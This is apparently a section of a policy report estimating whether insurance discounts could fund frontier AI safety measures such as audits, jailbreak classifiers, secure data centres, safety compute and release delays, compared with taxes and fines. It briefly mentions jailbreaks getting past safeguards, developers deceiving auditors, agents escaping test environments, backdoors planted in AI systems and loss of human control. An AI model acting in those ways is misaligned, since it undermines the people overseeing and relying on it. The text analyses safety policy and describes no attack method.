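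Lawsuits alone would make careful developers better off only if they were both frequent and expensive. If rushing permanently raised the yearly chance of a successful lawsuit by ten percentage points, each successful lawsuit would have to cost the developer $10 billion to cancel the $10 billion gain, at a 10% discount rate. Lawsuits as large as the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest payment Anthropic is known to have agreed to, would cancel only 15% of it. Insurers might not charge for this risk, because liability policies often exclude fines and the repayment of improper profits.

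### The cost of a month's delay

If Anthropic released a model a month late, it would lose the extra sales the model would have brought in and any customers who left for a rival and didn't return. It would not lose all of its monthly revenue, which was about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, because customers could still buy its current models, as Rojas notes of the November delay.

The table gives three cases. The share of revenue lost, the length of the loss and the 50% margin are assumptions. The margin is higher than Anthropic's overall operating margin because many of Anthropic's costs, such as research salaries, stay the same when sales fall.

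| Case | Share of revenue lost | How long the loss lasts | Lost sales | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release nothing new | 5% | 1 month | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| A rival gets ahead for a while | 10% | 3 months | $1.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Customers are slow to return | 15% | 12 months | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The losses of 10% and 15% are close to one month of Anthropic's recent growth. A 45% rise over three months is about 13% a month, so a company whose growth stopped for a month would earn roughly 12% less than it otherwise would have. Even the lowest case may be too high for a delay in pretraining. Anthropic has been renting extra computing power at high prices, and a postponed training run could free some of its chips to serve customers. The company might also make up the lost time by shortening another stage of development, though that could mean less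 testing.

An estimate based on Anthropic's valuation is higher. At a 10% discount rate, delaying all of the company's future earnings by a month would reduce its value by about 0.8%, or $12 billion at its offering price. This overstates the effect of one late model, because existing models would keep selling. It leaves out customers lost to rivals, but is still a reasonable upper figure unless the race is close to winner-takes-all.

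A month's delay therefore probably costs Anthropic between $0.1 billion and $12 billion, with the middle case of $0.9 billion the most useful single guess. The 1% share in the game corresponds to a delay of almost a year in the middle case, but less than a month on the valuation method. At the middle rate, Anthropic's six-week delay would cost about $1.3 billion, which is more than 400 years of the safety discount at $3 million a year.

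## What premium would be needed

The cost of a safety measure determines how large a premium would have to be before a discount could pay for it. Suppose the measure costs C a year and earns the developer a discount d, expressed as a share of the premium. With r as the rate on line, the discount covers the cost when

Premium = C ÷ d

Cover = C ÷ (d × r)

These formulas leave out the other two benefits in the decision rule, which are the fall in retained losses and any private gains, such as customers' trust. Where these benefits are large, a smaller premium would be enough. The assumed discount is 20% unless stated otherwise.

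### What the measures cost

An outside audit is probably the cheapest of the measures considered here. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of audit, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they must take on trust. By its rough estimates, a level-one audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a level-two audit, which it recommends for the most advanced developers, $1 million or more. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year, but they are not yet feasible.

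The premium needed for a $1 million audit is $5 million, compared with $15 million in the base case. The audit fee excludes staff time and the risk that auditors leak secrets, which may concern a developer more than the fee. A discount might also reward developers for audits they have already promised. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 under which independent auditors will assess their controls.

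An older estimate suggests that complying with even a full set of rules need not cost much. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest rules then under discussion at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model. If that investment were $1 billion, compliance would cost $0.7 million to $13.4 million.

Monitoring costs more because it takes computing power every time a customer uses a model. Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for attempts to extract dangerous information. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that adds about 1%. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. At that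 rate, serving them costs up to $6 billion a year. At $6 billion, the new classifiers would cost about $60 million a year and the old ones $1.4 billion.

The new classifiers would require a premium of $300 million, compared with $7.1 billion for the old version. Making the measure cheaper lowered the required premium more than any plausible discount could. Anthropic has already used the new classifiers on one of its models, with no sign that an insurer asked for them.

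Protecting a model from foreign spies is far more expensive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines Security Level 5 as protection that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale data centres with this protection would require "tens of billions" of dollars. Assuming a cost of $20 billion spread over ten years, a developer paying alone would spend $2 billion a year before interest and would need a $10 billion premium. Nevo proposes that the government own the facilities, so a developer might pay only part of this. Starting early would also reduce the cost, because building security into a data centre is cheaper than adding it later, as the think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

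Other proposals would reserve a share of computing power or research budgets for safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and a group of prominent researchers later asked for at least a third of AI research budgets. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

Suppose Anthropic raised that share to 20%. If all the compute that doesn't serve paying customers counts as research, the extra 14 percentage points would cost about $2.3 billion a year and would require a premium of about $11 billion. That assumption overstates the amount of research, because some of that compute serves free users. But replacing the compute at short notice would cost more than the average price.

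The bill would be similar at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research, 14 percentage points of research compute would cost $3.5 billion.

Taking compute from capability research also slows a developer down. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of a developer's total compute from capability research to safety delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by about 0.11 months. The extra 14 points of Anthropic's research compute equal about ten points of its total compute, so moving them would cause a delay of roughly a month.

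### Pricing a month's delay

Anthropic's revenue is about $5.65 billion a month. If releasing a model a month late loses 5% of one month's revenue, the delay costs $283 million. A 20% discount is worth that much only on a premium of about $1.4 billion, which buys about $28 billion of cover at a 5% rate on line. This premium and cover are each 94 times those in the base case. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a premium of about $1 billion and cover of $21 billion.

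The $283 million is lost revenue, some of which Anthropic would offset by saving on expenses. At the 50% margin assumed earlier, the lost profit is $141 million, which halves the premium and the cover. But a 5% loss for one month was the mildest of the earlier cases, which ranged from $0.1 billion to $12 billion. The calculation also assumes one delayed release a year, and three would triple the premium needed.

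The table puts the measures in order of cost. Every cost is an estimate, and the rates on line are assumptions.

| Measure | Yearly cost, equal to the break-even differential | Premium needed at a 20% discount | Cover at 1% | Cover at 5% | Cover at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | $1 million | $5 million | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Monitoring with the new classifiers | $60 million | $300 million | $30 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
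| One-month delay | $283 million | $1.4 billion | $141 billion | $28 billion | $14 billion |
| Security Level 5 data centres | $2 billion | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Safety's share of research compute raised from 6% to 20% | $2.3 billion | $11 billion | $1,100 billion | $230 billion | $110 billion |

At a 5% rate, every option except the audit needs more cover than OpenAI reportedly had. Even the delay needs more than $20 billion, which Trout estimates is the most cover one company could buy.

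### Whether the discount could be fair

An insurer will lose money if it gives a 20% discount for a measure that prevents few claims. On cover of L, a measure that lowers the yearly chance of a full loss by Δp saves the insurer Δp × L a year in expected claims. If the cover is $100 billion, cutting the chance by 0.1 percentage points saves $100 million a year. A discount of that size would pay for the monitoring but only about a third of the cost of the delay.

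The saving in claims pays for the whole measure only if the cover is at least C ÷ Δp, whatever the rate on line. If every measure in the table cut the yearly chance of a full loss by 0.1 percentage points, the audit would need at least $1 billion of cover, the monitoring $60 billion, the delay $283 billion and the larger share of compute $2.3 trillion.

With $28 billion of cover, a month's delay would have to cut the chance of a claim by one percentage point. If claims are 40% of the price, as assumed earlier, that chance starts at 2%, so the delay would have to halve it. A fall to 1.6% would be enough if the insurer also reduced its charges for expenses and capital in proportion, but the insurer would still have to hold the same capital.

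Whether a month's delay could halve the risk depends on how the developer uses the time. In Gan's model, slowing research makes a disaster more likely if safety knowledge doesn't grow in the meantime, because the developer spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. An insurer might have reason to offer a large discount for a month spent closing the gaps that let agents escape from a test environment, but would have no reason to offer one for a month spent waiting.

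In the same model, raising safety's share of all compute from 5% to about 15% lowers the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months from 75% to 58%. Cumulative hazard, the model's running total of risk, falls by about 38%. As a rough guide, applying the same fall to a 2% yearly chance of losing $230 billion would save an insurer about $1.7 billion a year, still less than the $2.3 billion cost. Gan's figures start from assumed risks, so an insurer can't use them to set a premium. They also concern a permanent loss of human control over AI, after which nobody may be left to make a claim.

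### What an insurer could detect

Insurers could not detect differences this small from claims records. Suppose each developer in one group has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and each developer in another has a 0.9% chance. A standard statistical test would need about 150,000 developer-years of records (one developer operating for one year) from each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Even distinguishing a 2% chance from a 1% chance would take about 2,300 developer-years from each group, and five developers would need 460 years to supply one group's records. If those five went a decade without a disaster, the yearly risk for each could still be almost 6%.

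Insurers would therefore have to model causes, as Trout expects, by dividing a possible disaster into steps and measuring the ones that happen often enough to study. One such step is a jailbreak, which tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a difference that an insurer could confirm with a few dozen attempts. In tests of the new system, people made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

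The insurer would still have to judge how much making one step safer reduces the chance of the whole disaster. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster that begins with a jailbreak. If the classifiers reduce that chance by the same proportion as they reduced the jailbreak success rate in tests, they cut it by 0.95 percentage points and save $950 million a year in expected claims. If most determined attackers would switch to another company's model, the cut might be 0.05 points, worth $50 million a year to an insurer that covers every developer. The same test results could therefore mean that the monitoring saves far more than it costs or slightly less.

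An audit could help the insurer check a developer's account of its safeguards. But Brundage and colleagues say that only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas an insurance policy usually lasts a year.

Developers' own estimates are much coarser than a tenth of a percentage point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic corrected its February assessment of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low". The original assessment had not considered the platforms where contractors worked.

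An insurer may not hear about such problems unless the policy requires the developer to report them. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023.

Sometimes the insurer would struggle even to verify that the developer had taken the measure. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research relies on best-effort labels, and its prospectus says it plans compute as a whole, not by individual workload. A developer could earn a discount by relabelling existing work, especially as some safety research also makes models more capable. An insurer also couldn't tell from a public release date whether the developer had delayed the release, but it could require a fixed number of weeks between the end of training and release.

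### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how much the delay must reduce the yearly chance of a full loss for the insurer's savings on claims to cover the discount.

| Assumption | Premium needed | Cover needed | Required fall in yearly chance of a full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: delay costs $283 million, 20% discount, 5% rate | $1.4 billion | $28 billion | 1 percentage point |
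| 10% discount | $2.8 billion | $57 billion | 0.5 points |
| 50% discount | $0.6 billion | $11 billion | 2.5 points |
| 1% rate on line | $1.4 billion | $141 billion | 0.2 points |
| 10% rate on line | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | 2 points |
| Delay costs $141 million | $0.7 billion | $14 billion | 1 point |
| Delay costs $0.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $90 billion | 1 point |
| Delay costs $12 billion | $60 billion | $1,200 billion | 1 point |

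The premium and the cover depend most on the cost of the delay, and both grow about 85-fold between its lowest and highest values. Over the ranges in the table, the discount changes both fivefold, and the rate on line changes the cover tenfold but does not affect the premium. At the highest cost, the premium would be 88% of Anthropic's revenue, so no discount could realistically pay for the delay.

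With a larger discount or a higher premium rate, a smaller policy would be enough, but the delay would have to reduce the risk by more. With a 50% discount at a 5% rate, the chance of a full loss would have to fall by 2.5 percentage points. If claims are 40% of the premium, that chance is only 2% to begin with, so the insurer could not fund the discount from lower claims even if the delay eliminated the risk.

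### When a higher premium stops improving care

Suppose again that the monitoring and the delay each cut the yearly chance of a full loss by 0.1 percentage points, and that the insurer passes on exactly what it saves in claims. The monitoring becomes worthwhile at $60 billion of cover and the delay at $283 billion. Raising compulsory cover from $60 billion to $280 billion would therefore increase the developer's premium without making the delay worthwhile. Trout's suggested $200 billion cap is in that range.

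Real developers can choose from many more than two precautions, so their care would rise more smoothly. But each extra precaution tends to cost more or prevent less than the one before, and eventually a higher premium mainly affects how much AI the developer builds and sells.

At first, the developer might raise its prices and lose some customers. The $11 billion premium in the earlier table is 17% of Anthropic's revenue and slightly more than its adjusted operating profit, so Anthropic would have to charge more, spend less on new models or lose money. It might also train or release models in a country that doesn't require the cover, unless the law applied to every model sold in the United States. A small developer might close. If the law required the same $28 billion of cover from every developer at the same rate, a company with $500 million of revenue would owe $1.4 billion a year. If small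 developers closed, the remaining companies would face fewer competitors, which could ease the race between them but would give them more power over their customers.

Less activity can be a good result when the expected harm outweighs the benefit, but a premium is a poor measure of that harm. A premium may discourage some worthwhile projects if only 40% of it pays for expected claims, and it may discourage too few projects if the worst disasters would cost far more than the policy's limit.

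### Taxes and fines of the same size

A flat tax of $1.4 billion a year would affect a developer's activity as much as a flat premium of that size, and would do as little to make the developer more careful. Cutting the tax by $283 million for a developer that delayed its release would create the same incentive as the insurance discount, without anyone having to provide $28 billion of cover.

The government could also drop the tax and fine developers $283 million for releasing too soon. An insurer would have to charge the full $1.4 billion premium because the safety discount is only part of it, but the whole fine can depend on the choice the government wants to change. If some offenders escaped, the fine would have to be larger: $566 million if regulators caught half of them, and $2.8 billion if they caught one in ten.

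A developer that obeys the rule never pays the fine, so the government can set the fine well above the likely cost of obeying. For a month's delay, it could choose $12 billion, the top of the range. A premium that large would be a heavy burden on careful developers too. The fine would still need a fair process, because a mistaken $12 billion penalty could ruin a small company. Existing fines can be far too low. The $1 million maximum under California's S.B. 53 is about the price of one level-two audit.

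Other dangerous industries already combine rewards and penalties. RAND, a research organisation, studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security standards. The bodies that set up those enforcement systems believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

Taxes and fines can also cover harm that never leads to a lawsuit. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's peacetime profits, and a liability premium probably wouldn't reflect the danger.

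Insurance pays victims, which a tax or fine does only if the government sets the money aside. But if claims are 40% of the price, only about $570 million of a $1.4 billion premium compensates victims, and the rest covers expenses and capital. A government could spend all of a $1.4 billion tax on compensation or safety research. That would cover about 60% of the cost of raising safety research's share of Anthropic's research compute to 20%. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, should fund safety research.

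Insurers can probably correct a mistaken price faster than a legislature can correct a bad tax, but a fine requires less precise knowledge. An insurer has to estimate how much a safety measure lowers the chance of disaster before it can offer a fair discount. The government can set an effective fine mainly by knowing what the measure costs, which it can estimate from the developer's accounts. It must still decide whether the measure is worth requiring, but it doesn't need to know whether the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points or by a full point, as long as either would justify the cost.
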